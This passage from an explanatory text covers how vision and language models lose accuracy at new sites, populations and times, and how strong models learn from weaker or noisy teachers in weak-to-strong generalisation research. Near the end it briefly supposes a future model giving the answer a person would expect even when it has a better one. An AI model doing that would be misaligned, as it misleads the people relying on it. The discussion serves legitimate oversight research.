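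Even a test on "new" sites can include photographs from the training data. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) tested models for British wildlife on photographs from MammalWeb, a volunteer project, and found that 1,039 of the 21,640 candidate photographs were already in the training archive. Fergus removed them, along with every other photograph from the same sequences. The check could find only exact copies, so resized ones may remain.

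### New telescopes

Galaxy Zoo asks volunteers about the shapes of galaxies, for example whether a galaxy has spiral arms. Zoobot, a model trained on their answers, predicts what share of volunteers would give each answer, so its scores measure agreement with the volunteers.

Aussel, Kruk and colleagues made imitation Euclid images before the space telescope had released its own, by blurring Hubble pictures, enlarging the pixels and adding noise (*Euclid preparation. XLIII. Measuring detailed galaxy morphologies for Euclid with machine learning*, 2024). They used these images, with volunteers' answers about the original pictures, to adapt Zoobot, a model already trained on 450,000 galaxies. After adaptation with only 1,000 galaxies, its predictions for broad questions, such as whether a galaxy is smooth, were on average within 10 percentage points of the volunteers' vote. For counting spiral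 arms or clumps, the difference was about 12 points even with 60,000 galaxies. Part of this difference may be unavoidable, because the volunteers had seen sharper pictures, in colour.

Zoobot still needed new labels for images from the real Euclid telescope. *Euclid* (2026) reports that 9,976 volunteers classified 114,000 of the telescope's galaxies to adapt Zoobot, which then supplied measurements for 380,111. *Galaxy Zoo* (2025) reports a similar need with another survey. Zoobot's largest disagreements with volunteers there hardly depended on the galaxies' distance, which suggests that the model was trained on too little data from that survey, not that distant galaxies are too hard to classify.

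Training a model on images from other telescopes first reduces the work of adapting it to a new one. In *Scaling Laws for Galaxy Images*, Walmsley, Bowles and colleagues (2024) compared models pretrained on everyday photographs with models also trained on 840,000 labelled galaxy images. After further training on five new astronomical tasks, the second group made 31% fewer errors on average. Larger models brought only modest extra gains, so Walmsley and colleagues suggest adapting a model to the field first and then collecting labels for the particular task.

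### New people

A reward model can also lose accuracy when it is used with a different group of people. Suppose 70% of people in one country prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one, but only 40% do in another. A model trained in the first country predicts "blunt" and matches 70% of choices there but only 40% in the second. Training it on comparisons from the second country would lead it to predict "tactful" there and match 60% of choices, the most that any single prediction can achieve.

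For the PRISM dataset (2024), Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people born in 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rate the responses. Different groups brought up different topics, and the models' ranking depended on whose ratings the researchers counted. People in a new population can therefore ask a model different questions and prefer different answers. The conversations were almost all in English, which probably hides some of the variation.

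Community Alignment (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models. The narrower range of responses limits what comparisons can teach a reward model. If someone asks whether to take a job far from ageing parents and every candidate response puts the career first, a contributor who would put the parents first cannot show it. Prompting a model to write deliberately different candidates helped alignment methods learn varied preferences, and the team then used this approach to collect nearly 200,000 comparisons in the five countries.

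These results show that preferences differ, as the Moral Machine did for moral judgements. They don't measure how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained in one country and used in another. Measuring that would require training the model on one population's choices and testing it on another's.

### Later times

Beery and colleagues alternated training and test days at their familiar cameras because splitting the photographs at a single date had made the task harder. Vegetation and animal numbers change with the seasons. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied this difficulty directly in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*. They divided the photographs from each of 546 cameras into periods of about a month or longer, trained a model on everything up to the end of one period, and tested it on the next.

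They started from BioCLIP 2, a model pretrained on pictures and names of living things that can identify more than 800,000 species. The researchers gave it a list of the species to expect at each camera. Without further training, its accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90% at 161 cameras but between 50% and 80% at 162 others. At 20 cameras chosen to cover this range, they compared several ways of adapting it:

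| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without further training | 75.8% |
| Ordinary retraining on the camera's past photographs | 53.2% |
| Retraining with two safeguards | 82.2% |
| The same safeguards, with training photographs from every period, including later ones | 90.4% |

Ordinary retraining made the model much worse, even though all the new labels came from the camera where it would be used. Change over time isn't the only reason, because at 214 of the 546 cameras ordinary retraining did worse than no retraining even with training photographs from every period. The two most common species make up about 71% of a typical camera's photographs, so retraining biases the model towards them and makes it worse at recognising rare ones. The safeguards were to adjust only a small set of numbers added to the model, leaving the original model unchanged, and to correct the training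 for how common each species was.

The rest of the problem is that one month's animals differ from the next month's. Jeon and colleagues measure this by adding up the changes in every species' share of the photographs:

shift = Σ |share in this period − share in the next|

and averaging the result over all pairs of neighbouring periods. If zebras fall from 60% to 30% and wildebeest rise from 40% to 70%, the shift is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Two cameras that the researchers show as examples averaged 0.12 and 0.77.

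Updating a model for a while and then stopping may not be enough to keep it accurate. At eight cameras that had run for more than a year, a model updated only during the first quarter of the periods averaged 73.1% on later photographs, one that was never adapted averaged 76.2%, and one updated throughout averaged 84.9%. But some updates do harm, and the simple rules that Jeon and colleagues tried for deciding when to update did about as well as choosing at random. A perfect rule would have been 11 points more accurate.

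### When familiar accuracy predicts unfamiliar accuracy

The straight line that Recht and colleagues found also appears in many other settings. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data and found a strong correlation for variants of ImageNet, satellite pictures and the iWildCam cameras. A model that does better on the familiar test usually does better on the new one too. Its two scores may still differ, and drawing the line requires correct labels from the new setting to measure the accuracy of at least a few models there.

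A team can estimate a model's accuracy in a new place without labelling photographs from there, by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when models' accuracy on new photographs plotted against their accuracy on familiar ones forms a straight line, the agreement between pairs of models forms nearly the same line. The team can fit the line to agreement, then use it to convert a model's accuracy on familiar photographs into an estimate for the new place.

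The correlation is weaker for some artificial distortions of pictures and for a test on tissue samples. The relationship can also curve when models rely on a clue that holds only in the training data, such as the coyotes' bush. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the points then form a crescent, and that estimates based on agreement between models are consistently too high. These estimates count the models' shared errors as successes. A trusted sample from the new place would reveal those errors.

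A test on familiar photographs also stops being informative when every model gets a nearly perfect score. Fergus trained versions of one British classifier on between 10% and 100% of the available labels, and all of them scored 0.99 out of 1 on familiar photographs. Versions built on a newer starting model also scored 0.99, but at MammalWeb's sites they were right about 90% of the time, roughly two percentage points more than the older versions. A model's own confidence is no substitute for testing at new sites, since in Jeon and colleagues' data it was only moderately related to accuracy at a new camera.

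### Has broad pretraining closed the gap?

Many current models train first on a huge, varied collection of pictures and then on the labels for a particular task. Segment Anything did well on other teams' datasets after this kind of broad training, but broad training alone usually isn't enough for wildlife. BioCLIP 2's accuracy varied widely between cameras, and *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP, a general model of pictures and text, scored low on iWildCam until it had trained on the task.

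The best results combine broad pretraining with a modest number of local labels. In the three African collections where SpeciesNet named 53% of species exactly, a regional model called DeepFaune-SSA reached 90.1%. It combined a widely trained animal detector with a classifier built on DINOv3, a general vision model, and added training on 52,292 labelled regional images. A simpler model trained on the same regional images reached only 55.6%. It found no animal in about a quarter of the pictures and correctly named 72% of the animals it did find, compared with about 92% for DeepFaune-SSA. The two models differ in design as well as in pretraining, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

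When Fergus switched to a newer starting model and changed nothing else, accuracy on the British photographs rose from 88.8% to 90.6%. Using ten times as many regional labels made no detectable difference. The newer starting model made no difference either on a smaller set of 1,850 photographs from MammalWeb contributors with no known overlap with the training archive.

The gap in accuracy between familiar and new sites is narrower than in 2018, but it remains. At new cameras, Beery and colleagues' classifier misidentified one in five cropped animals, and the best regional models now get one in ten pictures wrong. These models make hardly any mistakes at familiar sites.

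Local training also has drawbacks. All the African test pictures showed animals for which DeepFaune-SSA had a category, so the test could not include a case like the neighbouring reserve's leopards. In Britain, the first regional model labelled 407 roe deer as fallow deer, a species that appeared nowhere in the test. It also reported an animal in 29.7% of the empty frames, compared with 7.4% for SpeciesNet. The regional model's classifier had no "empty" category, so whenever the detector mistook a patch of background for an animal, the classifier assigned it a category anyway, most often "cat".

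## When a model becomes more accurate than the people who taught it

A model can make fewer errors than the people who labelled its training data. If volunteers get 30% of their labels wrong at random, a model trained on enough of those labels can learn to be right almost every time. But it will learn any mistake that the volunteers all make.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose volunteers sort photographs into jackals and bat-eared foxes, and each label has the same chance e of being wrong, whatever the picture shows. Take a rule whose true error rate is r. With only two possible answers, the rule disagrees with a label when exactly one of them is wrong:

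disagreement = r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e = e + (1 − 2e)r

If e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so the rule that disagrees least with the labels also has the fewest true errors. With e at 30%, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 34%. Training favours the perfect rule for the same reason a majority vote works, except that the votes are labels on many similar photographs instead of many people's labels on one.

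The model needs enough labels to tell 34% from 30%. The number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong, so it takes about four times as many labels when 45% are wrong as when 40% are. The model also has to learn a general rule instead of memorising the labels.

Wrong labels must be in the minority for each kind of animal, not just overall. If the volunteers call every jackal a fox, the model will too, just as it did with the Grant's gazelles. The outcome is the same if they call 60% of jackals foxes, because the most common label for a jackal is still wrong. More labels will only raise the model's confidence in that label.

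Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how much random error a neural network can tolerate. They added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one in a standard collection of handwritten digits. On average, 11 of every 101 labels were then correct, and each of the nine wrong digits accounted for 10. The network still read 91% of new digits correctly.

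In a second test, each correct label came with 20 added ones, and some wrong digits were more common than others. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong digit was nearly as common as the right one. With more noise, the network also needed more correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, about 2,000 when there were 10 random labels for each correct one and about 10,000 when there were 50.

In these experiments, the chance of a wrong label could depend on the digit but not on the particular image. But people's mistakes usually depend on the image. If contributors usually misread sevens with a crossbar, most labels for those sevens are wrong, and the network can learn the same mistake.

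### A small model teaching a large one

*Weak-to-strong generalisation* is the case in which a capable model trained on a weaker teacher's labels becomes more accurate than that teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest:

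1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, some of them wrongly.
3. Train a large pretrained model on the teacher's labels. This is the student.
4. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the ceiling.

They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

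If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 75% of the gap. The student must disagree with its teacher on at least 15% of cases, so it would score lower than an exact copy of the teacher on a test that used the teacher's labels as the answer key.

Students almost always beat their teachers, but by how much depended on the task:

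| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of the best extra method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and largest student |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Clear improvement, especially for large students |
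| Predicting which response people preferred, using ChatGPT's training data | About 10%, almost never above 20% | A further 10–20 percentage points |

The last task, reward modelling, is the closest to how developers train chatbots, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues list the reason as an open question.

A different method worked best for each task. For chess, they trained a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling examples for the next. For reward modelling, they first trained the student on the text of the responses, without any preferences. For the language tasks, they mixed the student's own answers into its training targets:

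target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer

The weight α rose to 0.75 for the largest students. If the teacher's label is 0 ("no") and the student's answer is 1 ("yes"), the target is 0.75, so training no longer pushes the student to switch to the teacher's answer. This is partly self-training, and it could fail in the same way if the student were confidently wrong. The method also relied on knowing roughly how common each answer was.

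Without such a method, large students often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen every example once, because they began to learn the teacher's mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment required correct labels.

Burns and colleagues also kept the teacher's error rate fixed and changed which labels were wrong. When they flipped labels at random, students often kept improving throughout training. When they put all the errors on the longest examples, students learned the pattern quickly. In the most extreme version, they added the teacher's opinion to every question, which made copying trivial. Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, down from about 20%, and the method that had recovered about 80% now recovered less than 5%.

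### What the student inherits

In one simple setting, a student's improvement exactly equals its disagreement with its teacher. Charikar and colleagues published this result in 2024. Suppose the labels are numbers, such as a zebra's weight, and the student picks the rule closest to the teacher's labels from a family of linear rules that includes the correct one. Then

teacher's squared error = squared disagreement + student's squared error

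where each term is an average over all cases. This is Pythagoras's theorem. The closest rule leaves a difference from the teacher that is at right angles to every rule in the family, including the correct one. If the teacher's error is 5 and the disagreement is 2, the student's error is 3.

For example, a teacher might overestimate zebras' weights in evening light and underestimate them at noon. A student model that can't represent the light can't copy this error, and the mistakes average out if the light is unrelated to the zebras' size. But if the teacher overestimates the weight of all stallions and the student can recognise a stallion, the student copies that error in full.

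*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) extends the result to students that can't represent the correct rule exactly. Such a student has a minimum error even with perfect labels, and it adds whatever part of the teacher's error it copies. It beats its teacher only if the part it filters out is larger than its own minimum error. For example, if that minimum is 2 and the teacher's error of 5 consists of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1, a student that filters out the larger part has an error of 2 + 1 = 3. Filtering out the smaller part instead leaves an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the teacher's.

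The most accurate teacher isn't always the best one to learn from, because a student may copy that teacher's small errors but filter out another teacher's larger ones. Methods like Dawid and Skene's estimate how reliable each labeller is, but not how much of each labeller's error a particular student will keep.

Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can settle the choice. They construct two situations with identical inputs, teachers' answers and trained students, but different correct answers. Training on the first teacher's labels increases the squared error by 1 in one situation and reduces it by 3 in the other, and the best weighting of the two teachers is reversed. Some correct labels are therefore necessary. The number needed depends on how many comparisons between teachers remain unresolved, which is at most one fewer than the number of teachers, and not on the size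 of the student. A modest trusted sample could be enough to choose between a few sources of labels. The proofs cover linear students whose training settings stay the same for every teacher, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a language model.

### Why pretraining matters

A model that can already separate jackals from foxes needs labels only to learn which group has which name, while an untrained model must also learn from the labels how to separate them.

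Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on two open language models with about seven billion parameters each, using 154 saved stages of Pythia-6.9B's pretraining and 317 of OLMo-7B's. At each stage, a teacher model with about one billion parameters labelled which responses were more helpful or less harmful, and the researchers used those labels to train a simple classifier, the student, on the larger model's internal numbers. For about the first 15 stages of Pythia, the student failed to beat its teacher. It later overtook the teacher and then levelled off.

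Success was closely related to how well a simple classifier could already read the relevant concept from the larger model's internal numbers. For Pythia on harmlessness, the classifier's performance explained about 90% of the variation in results. Yao and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model and a hard task, that a student starting from random numbers fails even with correct labels, but one starting close enough to the right answer can beat its teacher. They acknowledge other theoretical work in which students overtake teachers without pretraining in some settings, such as when strong limits on training prevent the student from fitting every label.

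### Predicting which labels to trust

Learning from a weak teacher still usually recovers only part of the gap, according to *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026). One response is to throw away the labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) do this with a small network that predicts whether each of the teacher's answers is correct, using the teacher's internal numbers at the end of the answer. They train the network on questions with known answers, use it to score the teacher's labels for other questions, and train the student only on the labels with the highest scores.

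| Task | Teacher | Student before training | Student trained on unfiltered labels | Student trained on trusted labels | Student trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

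The first row is less impressive than it looks, because the student was already 27 points more accurate than its teacher before it was trained on any labels. By Burns and colleagues' measure, it had already recovered 78% of the gap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery from the untrained student's score, so their percentages aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

Chess is a better test, since untrained students solved no puzzles in this set-up. The larger Qwen student did better on chess with trusted labels than with the same number of correct labels. The choice of puzzles explains most of this. The student scored 43.6% when trained on the selected puzzles with the official answers instead of the teacher's moves. About 95% of the teacher's moves on these puzzles matched the official answers, and where they differed, a chess program often rated the teacher's move higher. The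 selected puzzles were also easier than average, but random puzzles of the same difficulty didn't help the largest student.

The gains were larger when each student model became the teacher for the next. Training in a chain from the smallest Qwen model to the largest raised the final chess score from 44.1% to 48.2%. The OLMo2 models still performed well below the level reached by training on correct labels.

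A trust function needs correct labels for some related task. It transferred well to new questions in the same format, but poorly from multiple-choice questions to chess. A team can also read a model's internal numbers but has no equivalent for a volunteer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) uses only the labels and the items, so its approach would be easier to adapt to people. It sorts labels for steps in biological reasoning by whether several automated judges agree on a step and whether they also agree on the 20 most similar steps. The paper reports competitive results with fewer labels. But shared errors would pass both checks, so the volunteers' wrong labels for Grant's gazelles would get the highest rating.

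### Misleading clues and changed data

A teacher's mistakes are especially easy to copy when they follow a simple clue. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses four picture datasets with such clues. In one, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land, and only 5% of the original training pictures break the pattern.

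When the teacher had trained on pictures like these, the student gained most if its own pictures contained equally few exceptions. Raising the share of exceptions towards half reduced the gain, which is surprising because balanced data normally weaken a misleading clue. The likely reason is that the teacher mislabelled exceptions most often, so adding more of them gave the student more wrong labels of the same kind. When the teacher had trained on a balanced set of pictures, adding exceptions helped the student.

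In a simplified mathematical model, a student with enough labels always beats its teacher if both are trained on data with the same share of exceptions. If the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student can fail to beat its teacher however many labels it gets. So adding night photographs to a reserve's training data could make its model worse if an older model trained mainly on daylight photographs supplies the labels.

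Liu and colleagues address this by retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a formula that penalises it less for confidently disagreeing with a label. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models and data. On the bird pictures, accuracy for the worst-performing group was 21% higher than with ordinary training on the teacher's labels.

### From easy cases to hard ones

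Contributors may label easy cases reliably but not hard ones. A team could then discard the hard cases and hope for *easy-to-hard generalisation*, in which a model trained on correctly labelled easy cases can also solve harder ones.

Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which are rated for difficulty by how well people do on them. Training on puzzles rated 1,200 or lower improved accuracy on average, often for puzzles rated up to 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2,000, the models did about as well as before training, or slightly worse.

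Hase and colleagues got better results in 2024 with questions ranging from primary-school science to university subjects. Language models of up to 70 billion parameters often answered hard questions about as well when trained on easy questions as when trained on hard ones. Since labels for hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes, it can be better to collect labels for easy ones. In the same year, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues trained reward models on easier mathematics problems and used them to judge solutions to harder ones. This can work because checking a solution is often easier than finding it.

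Pretraining may explain why results were better on the science questions than on chess. The language models had probably learned much of the science already, and training on easy questions was enough to teach them what kind of answer to give. Hard chess puzzles require looking several moves ahead, which easy puzzles may not teach. Trust functions also became less reliable on harder material. When a function trained on one mathematics collection was applied to a harder one, only 69% of the labels it selected were right, compared with at least 95% in the other main tests.

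### From model teachers to human ones

The teachers in the weak-to-strong experiments above were models, but the hope is that people can also supervise a system more capable than themselves, because they don't have to teach it the skill. Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some sense of whether the code does what the user asked, so imperfect labels might be enough to draw out that knowledge. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) emphasises that students succeeded even on hard problems where the small teacher had failed. Larger students also copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones. If people's mistakes are mostly individual slips, a capable model should filter out many of them.

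Burns and colleagues themselves name two important ways in which their set-up may be too optimistic:

- **Human mistakes may be easier to copy.** The students had not trained to imitate small models, but language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and are very good at predicting what people will say. A future model might learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it has a better one.
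- **The answers may have been in the pretraining data.** People had already written about many of the test questions, or similar ones. Nobody has written down the answers to questions that are beyond human ability, and knowledge of that kind may be harder to draw out.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports a test of the second concern using pictures. AlexNet, which is about 57% accurate on ImageNet, labelled pictures for a stronger student model that had already learned from unlabelled images. The student reached 64% with AlexNet's labels and 75% with correct ones, so AlexNet's labels recovered 42% of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the student's best. This is encouraging, though people can still recognise everything in the pictures. The first concern is more serious, because students recovered almost nothing when their teacher's errors were trivial to copy.

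People also make many of the same mistakes, such as approving persuasive wrong answers, and collecting more labels won't remove them. Using the student as a reward model could also lead to over-optimisation, even if the student had recovered most of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues left testing this to future work.

Success is also hard to measure, because every figure for the gap recovered depends on correct labels, which people won't have for questions none of them can answer. A student that disagrees with its human teachers may be right or may be making a new kind of mistake, and Li and Cai's two situations show that unlabelled data isn't always enough to determine which. For some questions, the answer becomes available later, as when a laboratory tests a predicted drug or a program fails in use. For others, Burns and colleagues suggest an experiment with people whose limits are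 known. Eight- and nine-year-olds would label the examples, researchers would train a strong model on those labels, and adults would check what it learned.
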